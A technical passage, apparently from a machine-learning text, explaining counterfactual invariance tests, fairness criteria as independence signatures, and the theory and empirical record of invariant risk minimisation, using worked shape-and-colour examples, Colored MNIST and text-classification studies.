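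Prediction is *anti-causal* when the label causes the input. A reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, so predicting the star rating from the text is anti-causal. The nuisance factor is genre, and replacing Adam Sandler's name with Hugh Grant's should not change the predicted rating. If Sandler tended to appear in good comedies and in bad films in other genres, his name would belong to the shared part.

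Predicting a diagnosis from the hospital records that Feder and colleagues describe is anti-causal, since the diagnosis shapes the notes, whereas content moderation is causal, since moderators judge a post by its text. Some tasks could be either causal or anti-causal. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have had the label in mind, or an annotator may have chosen it after reading the text.

### Two tests that need no edited inputs

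Nobody observes both versions of an input, but an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy certain independence conditions that can be checked in ordinary data that record the nuisance factor. Veitch and colleagues derive these conditions, called *signatures*, from the causal graph. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

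| How the data arose | What every invariant classifier satisfies |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Input causes label, with confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Input causes label, with selection but no confounding | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The last row also requires the association to be *purely spurious*, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what $W$ and the nuisance value give.

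The shape-and-colour graph, $C \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S$, is anti-causal because the label causes the shape. Colour and shape are related only through the label, so they are unrelated among objects with the same label. If shape caused the label, the graph would be $C \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$. Colour and shape would then be unrelated overall but related among objects with the same label, because if an object has label 1 despite its site, its shape is probably the reason.

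Suppose the label records whether visitors liked an object. Shape and site are independent, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Visitors like 90% of the objects when shape and site are both 1, 50% when only one of them is, and 10% when neither is. Colour matches the site 90% of the time, as before. The table shows how often the shape-only classifier predicts class 1.

| | All objects, colour 1 | All objects, colour 0 | Label 1, colour 1 | Label 1, colour 0 |
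|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes shape | 66% | 34% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape causes label | 50% | 50% | 65% | 79% |

The classifier ignores colour in both rows, but it fails the overall test in the first row and the within-label test in the second. A tester who picks the wrong test will therefore reject a sound classifier.

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) proves a general version of the result in the first row. It considers classifiers whose average loss stays the same however strongly the label and the nuisance factor are correlated. When the label causes the input, the best of these classifiers fails the overall test if the label and the nuisance factor are correlated at all.

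Even the right test can reject a sound classifier if the causal graph omits a relevant difference, such as one hospital's pneumonia patients being sicker than another's. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a signature in such a case discards more information than necessary.

*UNMASK* uses a test similar to the within-label test as a quick first screen. It takes training texts that contain a cue but whose true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often for these texts than when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass this screen undergo counterfactual tests, which take more work. In the example, the colour-following classifier predicts class 1 for every object with label 0 and colour 1, and for none with label 0 and colour 0. The shape-only classifier predicts class 1 for 25% of the objects in each group.

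### Why passing is not proof

A classifier can satisfy a signature without being invariant, because a signature describes groups and invariance concerns individual inputs. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example in which an independent coin toss decides whether the output equals the nuisance value or its opposite. The output is 1 half the time whatever the nuisance value, so it is independent of the nuisance. Yet changing the nuisance with the coin toss held fixed would reverse every output.

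Provably, no set of independence conditions limits how often a classifier's predictions change when the nuisance factor changes. But the frequency of each prediction can limit it. For example, if a classifier predicts class 1 for 10% of inputs at each of two nuisance values, and nothing confounds the comparison, at most 20% of its predictions can flip when the nuisance value is switched.

A screen like the one in *UNMASK* could therefore discard a cue that strongly moves predictions in both directions. Veitch and colleagues add that a signature can mislead if some nuisance values never occur in the data, or if the graph omits a common cause of the nuisance and the input.

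Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use no variable downstream of the nuisance. If the nuisance affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. "Almost all" means, roughly, that a model with randomly chosen probabilities would have no chance of being an exception. Pictures of coloured objects are an exception, because repainting an object changes its pixels but leaves its outline recoverable from them. A classifier can therefore take pixels as input and still ignore colour. The result is more worrying for an attribute such as a person's sex, which may affect many recorded variables in ways that nobody can undo.

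### What carries over to a new domain

Veitch and colleagues call two domains *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and the same label frequencies, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in how examples enter the dataset. Their transfer theorem concerns the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss in the training domain, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. This classifier also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier in every compatible domain, provided that one of these conditions holds:

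1. The label causes the input.
2. The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, and there is no confounding, though there may be selection.
3. The input causes the label, the association is purely spurious, there is no selection, and the effects of $W$ and the confounder on the label add together.

In the first case, the reason is Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y \mid W) \propto P(W \mid Y)\, P(Y)$$

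Neither factor on the right changes between compatible domains, so the best prediction from $W$ doesn't change either. When the shape is 1, the chance of label 1 is 75% at every site where the labels are evenly split.

The theorem says which invariant classifier is best, but not how good it will be. Makar and D'Amour supply the missing guarantee for the anti-causal case. Let $R_{zy}$ be the average loss on cases with nuisance value $z$ and label $y$. The loss in a new domain is

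$$R = \sum_y P(y) \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z \mid y)\, R_{zy}$$

If the classifier passes the within-label test, $R_{zy}$ is the same for every $z$, so the new weights make no difference. Passing the test is therefore enough to protect average accuracy against this kind of shift, even if the classifier is not counterfactually invariant. For example, the classifier described under worst-group accuracy, which is 75% accurate in every group but flips on half of its inputs, keeps its 75% accuracy at every compatible site. Invariance matters for individual patients, whose diagnoses could otherwise depend on which hospital they went to.

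The condition on label frequencies often fails in practice. Pneumonia labels were about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. In the example, if only 10% of the objects at a new site have label 1, the chance that an object with shape 1 has label 1 falls from 75% to 25%. The best invariant classifier then always predicts label 0 and is right 90% of the time, while the old shape-only classifier is still right 75% of the time. If the new label frequency is known, the old classifier is easy to correct by multiplying its odds of 3 to 1 for label 1 by the new ratio of label 1 to label 0, which is 1 to 9.

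A failure of additivity is harder to repair. Suppose visitors at some sites like 90% of the objects with shape 1 and 10% of those with shape 0, while visitors at other sites have the opposite preferences. If 80% of the training objects come from the first kind of site, shape agrees with the label 74% of the time. In a domain where only 20% of the objects come from those sites, it agrees 26% of the time, so the shape-only classifier is worse than guessing. If colour reveals the kind of site with 90% reliability, a classifier that uses colour to decide how to interpret the shape is 82% accurate in both domains. Ignoring the nuisance factor therefore lowers accuracy in both.

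A shared part can cause similar trouble in the causal direction. If enthusiasm affects how detailed a review is, an invariant classifier for helpfulness must ignore detail. But if detail makes only relevant reviews more helpful, how strongly relevance predicts helpfulness depends on the share of reviews that are detailed, which may vary between domains.

### When invariance is the safest choice

Someone who knows only that the new domain will be compatible might want the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Veitch and colleagues prove that this is not always the invariant classifier. In their counterexample, the input is 1 only if the label and the nuisance factor are both 1. For example, a stain might make a disease visible, so that a slide shows a dark mark only if the patient is ill and the hospital uses the stain. The mark proves illness, but an invariant classifier can't use it,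 because the same patient's slide would have no mark at a hospital that doesn't use the stain. The invariant classifier must therefore give every patient the same prediction.

If half of the patients are ill, that prediction is right half the time. Diagnosing illness when the slide has the stain and health otherwise is always at least as accurate, and it is 75% accurate if half of the ill patients' slides have the stain.

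The invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss if the conditions of the transfer theorem hold, the association is purely spurious, the shared part adds no information about the label, and every nuisance value occurs with more than one label. This is because a classifier that gains from the nuisance on certain combinations of nuisance and label will lose in another compatible domain that selects the same nuisance values with other labels.

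The guarantee therefore covers sites where the relation between colour and the label has reversed. Anyone who can rule out such sites may do better with a classifier that uses colour, as the worst-case accuracies over a narrower range of shifts showed.

### Training classifiers to pass

Veitch and colleagues turned the signatures into penalties for training. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two distributions which is zero only when they are identical. For two nuisance values, the training objective is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times one of these penalties:

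$$\text{overall: } \text{MMD}(P_0, P_1) \qquad \text{within-label: } \sum_y \text{MMD}(P_{0,y},\, P_{1,y})$$

Here $P_z$ is the distribution of predictions at nuisance value $z$, $P_{z,y}$ is that distribution among cases with label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty requires a record of the nuisance factor but only one training environment.

They first tested the penalties on Amazon clothing reviews with an artificial nuisance, using BERT, an early language model. A random bit determined which of two meaningless suffixes they attached to very common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the bit matched the label, a good or bad star rating, only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual, so they could directly count how often predictions flipped. The data are anti-causal, and the within-label penalty cut the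 flip rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The overall penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and using that penalty to make predictions insensitive to the suffix greatly reduced accuracy.

Further experiments used the star rating, a stand-in for sentiment, as the nuisance. The causal task was to predict helpfulness votes, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The experiments changed the sentiment by swapping positive and negative adjectives, a crude edit because the rest of the review still expresses the original opinion. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. On the anti-causal task, the overall penalty made predictions more sensitive.

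The accuracy results followed the theory. In training, label and sentiment agreed 30% of the time. As agreement rose in the test sets, ordinary models became much less accurate, and at 80% agreement they did worse than chance on the helpfulness task. Models with the matching penalty were more stable, but they were slightly less accurate on data like the training set. The researchers created these shifts by resampling reviews or moving the threshold for "helpful", which guaranteed the balanced labels that the theorem requires. The experiments therefore confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often that happens.

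Makar and D'Amour ran a similar test on chest X-rays. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then varied this association across six test sets. An ordinary network did best on data like the training set but deteriorated quickly on the other test sets. The overall penalty made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction. Because women in the training data had pneumonia more often, the network could equalise its predictions between the sexes only by lowering women's scores.

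The within-label penalty should have worked, but it left some dependence on sex. In each training batch of 64 images, about 19 would show pneumonia, and only about two of those would be of men, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The most stable version reweighted the data to break the link between sex and pneumonia, then applied the overall penalty.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of shift. They also compared penalties that enforce different conditions, using pictures of toys in which the lighting depended on the type of toy. The correct condition, independence within each label and environment, gave 85.4% accuracy in a new environment. Independence within each label alone gave 79.7%, and overall independence gave 72.7%.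 Kaur and colleagues conclude that incorrect conditions hurt generalisation, but on this dataset both incorrect conditions still beat ordinary training, which reached 65.5%, at least when the penalty's strength was well chosen. With a stronger penalty, accuracy under an incorrect condition fell below 40%.

The same choice arises for the reward models that developers use to train language models. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalise any overall dependence of the reward on a nuisance such as answer length. They note that this independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. In one of their datasets, they add "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. A reward model that judged only correctness would give higher average scores to answers with this phrase, so it would fail a test of overall independence,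 just as the shape-only classifier does. Their other variant avoids this problem by applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

### Fairness criteria as signatures

When the nuisance factor is a protected attribute such as race or sex, fairness researchers call counterfactual invariance *counterfactual fairness*, overall independence *demographic parity*, and within-label independence *equalised odds*. The last two usually conflict, as they do for the shape-only classifier. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could take counterfactual fairness as the underlying aim and use the causal structure to choose between them, but they leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

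*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends this to a third criterion, *calibration*, which requires that among people who get the same prediction, the label is equally common in each group. Anthis and Veitch tested all three criteria on census income records with a simulated protected attribute, adding a different bias to the training data for each. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and a counterfactually fair one.

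| Source of bias | Matching criterion | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Fair, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group affects recorded label | Demographic parity | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection by group and label | Equalised odds | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection by group and input | Calibration | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

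Fairness appears to reduce accuracy on the biased data, but on unbiased data the fair classifier is as accurate or slightly more accurate. In each case, the fair classifier came within 0.003 of zero on the first two matching criteria and within 0.004 on calibration.

Anthis and Veitch prove that in these three settings the matching criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, assuming *faithfulness*, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. Passing the test would then prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair, but the coin-toss example violates the assumption. Exact cancellation is unlikely by accident, but training a classifier to pass the test rewards cancellation. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness for such a classifier than for one not trained to pass. Reassuringly, Veitch and colleagues counted flips directly and found that they fell.

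The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White, and whether he would have had different parents, schooling or neighbours. Equalised odds can be assessed without answering that question, which is why Makar and D'Amour prefer to work with accuracy across shifts.

For language models, researchers must also decide when invariance is desirable. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects the correct answer. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups.

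Open-ended answers have no class label to compare, so one of their methods compares reward scores. The reward model was biased and scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. To avoid this bias, they swapped the demographic words in one answer and scored both answers under the same prompt. Their training reduced the gaps on pairs where the demographic difference was irrelevant, and the models still adapted to it where it mattered.

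### Why correlations cannot choose the nuisance

Each of these tests requires someone to name a nuisance factor first. A list of words that correlate with the label could not replace that judgement because, as in Eisenstein's toy grammar, a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. Balancing the data could not replace it either. With equal numbers of good and bad reviews of each food, "pizza" would no longer predict the label, but "delicious" and "not" usually still would.

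Negation is the hardest case because researchers often treat it as a nuisance. In MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, annotators used more negation words when writing contradictions. Veitch and colleagues found that the within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on this dataset but slightly reduced overall accuracy, and that the overall penalty did not help.

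Inserting "not" into a sentence can change the correct answer, so a model that ignored the word would get those cases wrong. Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the nuisance as the writer's intention to use negation, with the label held fixed. The counterfactual is then a different sentence that expresses the same relation without negation, and a model can use the word "not" and still give the same answer to both. This definition relies on knowing that annotators received a label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it, which can't be learned from counts of words and labels.

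## How is it related to invariant risk minimisation?

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) requires only a record of which environment each example came from, whereas training a classifier to pass an independence test requires a record of the nuisance factor for every example. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They reasoned that a correlation whose strength differs between environments should not be trusted in a new one. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is incidental, but developers lose this evidence if they pool and shuffle the photographs.

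### From the worst environment to an invariant predictor

The aim of IRM is a low loss in the worst environment:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment where the classifier might be used. This is the worst-case error over a set of shifts, except that it uses a general loss instead of counting mistakes, and the developer has data from only a few of the environments.

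Minimising the largest loss over the training environments is not enough to make a classifier robust to spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training losses, so the classifier keeps any correlation that helps in every training environment.

IRM instead splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that takes the representation as its input. The representation *elicits an invariant predictor* if one and the same $w$ is optimal in every environment. For cross-entropy and squared error, this is equivalent to

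$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both environments. With labels 0 and 1, it means that among inputs with the same representation, label 1 is equally common everywhere. IRM selects the pair with the lowest total training loss that meets this condition:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \underset{\bar w}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

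The problem has two levels because each constraint is itself a minimisation.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise with variance 1. In one training environment $\sigma^2$ is 10, and in the other it is 20. A least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

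| Inputs to the regression | Coefficient | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | $X_1$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| Both | $X_2$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments. (A regression on nothing, which always predicts zero, is also invariant, but its loss is higher.)

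ERM relies mostly on $X_2$ because doing so greatly reduces the training error. Using both inputs gives a mean squared error below 1, while using $X_1$ alone gives 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. When trained on equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM predicts $0.06X_1 + 0.94X_2$. If someone set $X_2$ to a million without affecting $Y$, that prediction would be off by more than 900,000. The set of all environments includes interventions that set $X_2$ to arbitrarily large values, so any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case loss infinite.

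In theory, the ideal predictor uses only the target's direct causes. It excludes $X_2$ because $X_2$ is an effect of the target, and an intervention could change effects. Taken literally, this rule would also exclude shape in the shape-and-colour example, because the label causes the shape. IRM can keep shape only if the link between label and shape is the same in every environment.

### The practical penalty

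The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In this version, called IRMv1, $\Phi$ produces the final output (the log-odds, for a classifier) and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient is zero if making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The strength of the penalty is $\lambda$, and setting it to zero gives ERM.

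Suppose a classifier uses only colour and assigns probability $q$ to the label that the colour indicates. If colour agrees with the label at rate $r$, the gradient of the log loss is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \times (q - r)$. This is zero when $q = r$ or $q = 0.5$, so if two environments have different rates, the gradient can be zero in both only when $q = 0.5$.

With rates of 90% and 80% and $q = 0.85$, the two squared gradients add up to 0.015. A shape-only classifier that is right 75% of the time has no penalty, but its total log loss is higher by 0.28. So $\lambda$ must exceed about 19 before the shape-only classifier has a lower IRMv1 objective than the classifier with $q = 0.85$. With rates of 86% and 84%, $\lambda$ must exceed about 460. The required $\lambda$ grows as the environments become more alike, and if they are identical, no $\lambda$ is large enough.

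### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

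| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These accuracies also give a lower bound on the effect of intervening on colour. The experimenters chose each colour from the label alone, so digits with the same label are otherwise alike in both colours. Accuracy must then change in proportion to the rate at which colour and label agree, which averages 85% in training and is 10% in the test. This implies that ERM's network was about 94 percentage points more accurate on digits whose colour agreed with the label, and IRM's about 5 points. Recolouring every digit would therefore have flipped at least 94% of ERM's predictions and at least 5% of IRM's.

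The 66.9% somewhat overstates IRM's performance because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM network's settings partly by its test accuracy, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. When Kamath and colleagues drew settings at random (and used squared error), IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But when they chose the settings using only the training environments, as a developer would have to, the resulting network did worse on the test than one that always outputs zero.

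### Neither property implies the other

IRM requires the relation between the label and the representation to be the same in every environment. The worst-case prediction change measures how far the classifier's output moves when someone sets the nuisance factor. A classifier can satisfy IRM's condition and still have a large worst-case prediction change, or violate the condition and have a small one.

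Suppose colour and label agree 82% of the time in every training environment. Then 82% of the objects with colour 1 have label 1 in each environment, and a classifier that uses only colour satisfies IRM exactly. Repainting an object from colour 1 to colour 0 changes the classifier's output from 0.82 to 0.18, and repainting flips every decision. IRM may even favour colour over shape. If a poor camera lowers the reliability of shape from 75% to 60% in one environment, shape no longer meets the IRM condition, but colour still does.

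Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) got a similar result when they tried IRM on coloured digits in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*. They gave each digit two colours of its own and mixed them 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. They had expected IRM to apply in theory. But each colour belonged to a single digit, so colour identified the digit with certainty in both environments, and IRM had no basis for discarding it.

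The opposite failure occurs if the two collection sites in the original example serve as the environments. At site 1, 90% of the objects have label 1, and at site 0 only 10% do. The chance that an object with shape 1 has label 1 is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 0.964 \quad \text{at site 1,} \qquad \frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9 \times 0.25} = 0.25 \quad \text{at site 0.}$$

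Every classifier on these images fails IRM, including the shape-only classifier, which doesn't respond to colour, and a classifier that ignores its input. This is because, whatever an object looks like, it has label 1 at least 75% of the time at site 1 and at most 25% of the time at site 0. A classifier can bring the IRMv1 penalty down to zero, for example by outputting 0.5 for every image.

Resampling each site to balance its labels would fix this, because examples with shape 1 would then have label 1 with probability 75% at both sites. But it would also remove the correlation between site and label, and therefore between colour and label. Ordinary training on the resampled pool would then also produce a classifier that ignores colour, so IRM would have no advantage.

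### When the two agree

IRM can produce a classifier that ignores the nuisance factor only if the relation between the nuisance and the label varies enough across environments that no nuisance information predicts the label equally well in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. The core feature must also have the same relation to the label in every environment for the classifier that ignores the nuisance to satisfy IRM.

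With confounded data, whether these conditions hold depends on which part of the causal graph varies. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three cases, which look like this in the shape-and-colour example:

| What differs between the environments | Values | Label 1 among colour 1 | Label 1 among shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often colour matches the site | 90%, 70% | 82%, 66% | 75%, 75% |
| How often the label matches the site | 90%, 70% | 82%, 66% | 75%, 75% |
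| Which site the images come from | site 1, site 0 | 90%, 10% | 96%, 25% |

In the first two rows, each environment contains equal numbers of images from both sites.

Grunenwald and colleagues use the first kind of variation in their experiments, since it doesn't change what causes the label. The second kind can make IRM fail when the input causes the label, but it doesn't in this example, where the labels stay balanced and shape remains exactly as reliable as before. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore go too far in describing it as a violation of IRM's assumptions that always makes IRM fail. The third kind changes how common each value of the confounder is. It counts as a valid intervention under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition, because the site affects the label in the same way throughout. But the classifier isn't given the site, so the intervention changes the best prediction it can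 make from the shape.

In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) describe conditions under which ignoring the nuisance is also the best policy. They study models that predict the sound of an event from a video of it, and assume that once the event and its distance are known, the object's appearance adds no information about the sound. Under this assumption, when appearance no longer depends on the event, the most accurate predictor that ignores appearance is also the most accurate of all predictors. That predictor also satisfies IRM, because the average sound for a given event and distance is the same in every environment.

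The shape-and-colour data violate the assumption. Among objects with shape 1, the chance of label 1 is 40% when the observed colour is 0 and 93% when it is 1, because colour reveals the site. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result nearly follows from the definitions. The result also requires the developer to know every confounded nuisance and to be able to change each one without altering the event.

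### Too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are varied and numerous enough. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $r$, the theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments. For example, an input with ten dimensions and a representation of rank five would require at least eight.

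*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper threshold for the number of environments IRM needs. In its model, the features are normally distributed, with means that depend on the label. This dependence is the same in every environment for the core features but varies between environments for the nuisance features. If the observed input is a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best classifier on the core features when there are more environments than nuisance dimensions. Otherwise, except in degenerate cases, its optimal solution uses nuisance features.

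An example with two nuisance features and two environments shows why. Suppose label 1 raises the average colour reading by 2 and the average brightness reading by 1 in the first environment, and by 1 and 2 in the second. Label 0 lowers them by the same amounts. Neither reading has a stable relation to the label, but label 1 raises their sum by 3 in both environments. If the noise is also the same in both, the sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition and improves accuracy, so IRM uses it. The classifier will then do badly at a new site where label 1 lowers both readings. A third training environment where label 1 raises both readings by 2 would have ruled out the sum, because the sum would rise by 4 there. No other weighted combination of the two readings would satisfy the condition in all three environments.

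Kamath and colleagues prove a more optimistic result, which seems to conflict with this one but assumes a finite number of possible inputs. If the environments vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with some underlying parameters, two of them are almost always enough to find every predictor that is invariant across the rest. Because the inputs are finite in number, there are only finitely many ways to group them, and a group will rarely have the same relation to the label in two environments by accident. With continuous readings, a learner can adjust the weights until the relations match.

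Rosenfeld and colleagues show that more environments may not help when the input is a non-linear function of the features. They construct a predictor that uses only core features for inputs typical of the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution on all others. Its penalty is almost zero because so few training inputs are atypical. With 100 nuisance dimensions and unit noise, one version differs from the invariant predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a new environment far from all the training ones, the predictor behaves like the ERM solution on nearly every input. If the nuisance correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error exceeds 97%.

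This proves that a bad solution exists that scores almost perfectly on the objective, even with unlimited data, though it doesn't show that training a network would find it. A low penalty is therefore no evidence of robustness in unfamiliar conditions.

### The gap between the penalty and true invariance

Kamath and colleagues identified a different fault, which arises even in a problem with two binary inputs. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. They calculated the optimal predictors for squared error exactly, assuming unlimited data. The first column gives the result for IRM in its original form, and the last column gives the result for the penalty when $\lambda$ is very large.

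| | True invariance | ERM | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label that shape indicates, if colour agrees with shape | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, if colour disagrees | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Change when someone changes the colour | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Loss in the training environments | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

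The penalty made the predictor depend on colour more than the ERM predictor did. All three predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy and a flip rate of zero.

This happens because the penalty depends on only a single average in each environment. The predictor in the last column is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel out, so rescaling all the outputs would not reduce the loss. True invariance would require the confidence to be right at each output. Adding more environments of this kind does not help, because the average changes linearly with the reliability of colour, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes in all of them.

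Whether this fault appears depends on how often shape and colour match the label. At the original Colored MNIST rates, where shape matches the label 75% of the time, the IRMv1 penalty leads to the truly invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured at the rates in their own example, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse.

IRM has two further problems even without the penalty. More than one predictor may be invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss may not be the safest. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of a second invariant predictor varies across environments from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second has the lower loss in every training environment, IRM will choose it.

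The other problem is sampling noise. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM as doubly underspecified, because developers see only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. In a finite sample, a core feature's error rate will differ slightly between environments even if the true rates are equal. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing a shape error rate of 25% to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in three environments, and made similarly small changes for colour. Strictly enforcing a zero penalty then left only the predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty must therefore be heavy enough to exclude colour but light enough to tolerate noise in shape, and there is no established way to choose its strength without data from the new environment.

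### Later tests

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, by Adragna, Creager and colleagues, was the first application of IRM to toxic comments. IRM made the classifier less dependent on one correlation, but the classifier apparently relied on another. The researchers selected online comments so that mentions of a demographic group coincided with toxicity 80% and 90% of the time in two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test. For comments about Black people, test accuracy was 48.2% with ERM and 58.1% with IRM. IRM also did better for comments about Muslim and LGBTQ people, but not for those about neurodiverse people. The researchers estimated that a classifier that ignored the group could reach about 80%.

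They then gave both models an explicit record of whether each comment mentioned the group. ERM's test accuracy for comments about Black people dropped by 9.4 points, and IRM's by 2.1. IRM's smaller drop is better evidence than the accuracies alone that it had made the model rely less on group mentions.

To find out what IRM was using instead, Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. Only the sum retains information about length. IRM's test accuracy was 62.3% with sums and 50% with averages, so they concluded that it relied on comment length. The evidence is indirect, because averaging also makes the input values much smaller, which could affect training under a heavy penalty. But length is a plausible example of a feature that is stable across the training environments and unrelated to what makes a comment toxic. Padding comments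 with neutral text would test directly whether IRM relies on length.

More recent results for IRM on text are better. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, using two environments in which an inserted word matched the label to different degrees. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ERM across all nine combinations of dataset and causal structure. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. IRM's advantage generally grew with the difference between the environments.

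For confounding, IRM beat ERM by 6.9, 13.7 and 45.5 points on the three datasets. However, the paper's table of results for different penalty strengths shows ERM ahead of IRM on every confounded dataset at every level of label noise, although the text says IRM always won. The table may come from a milder shift or contain mislabelled rows. Either way, the evidence that IRM helps with confounding is weaker than its nine wins suggest.

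One of their experiments comes close to an intervention test. They inserted the name of Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler into film reviews, linking Freeman with praise and Sandler with criticism in the training data. They then tested the classifier on each test review twice, once with each name.

| | Original review | Name agrees with label | Name disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
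| IRM | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

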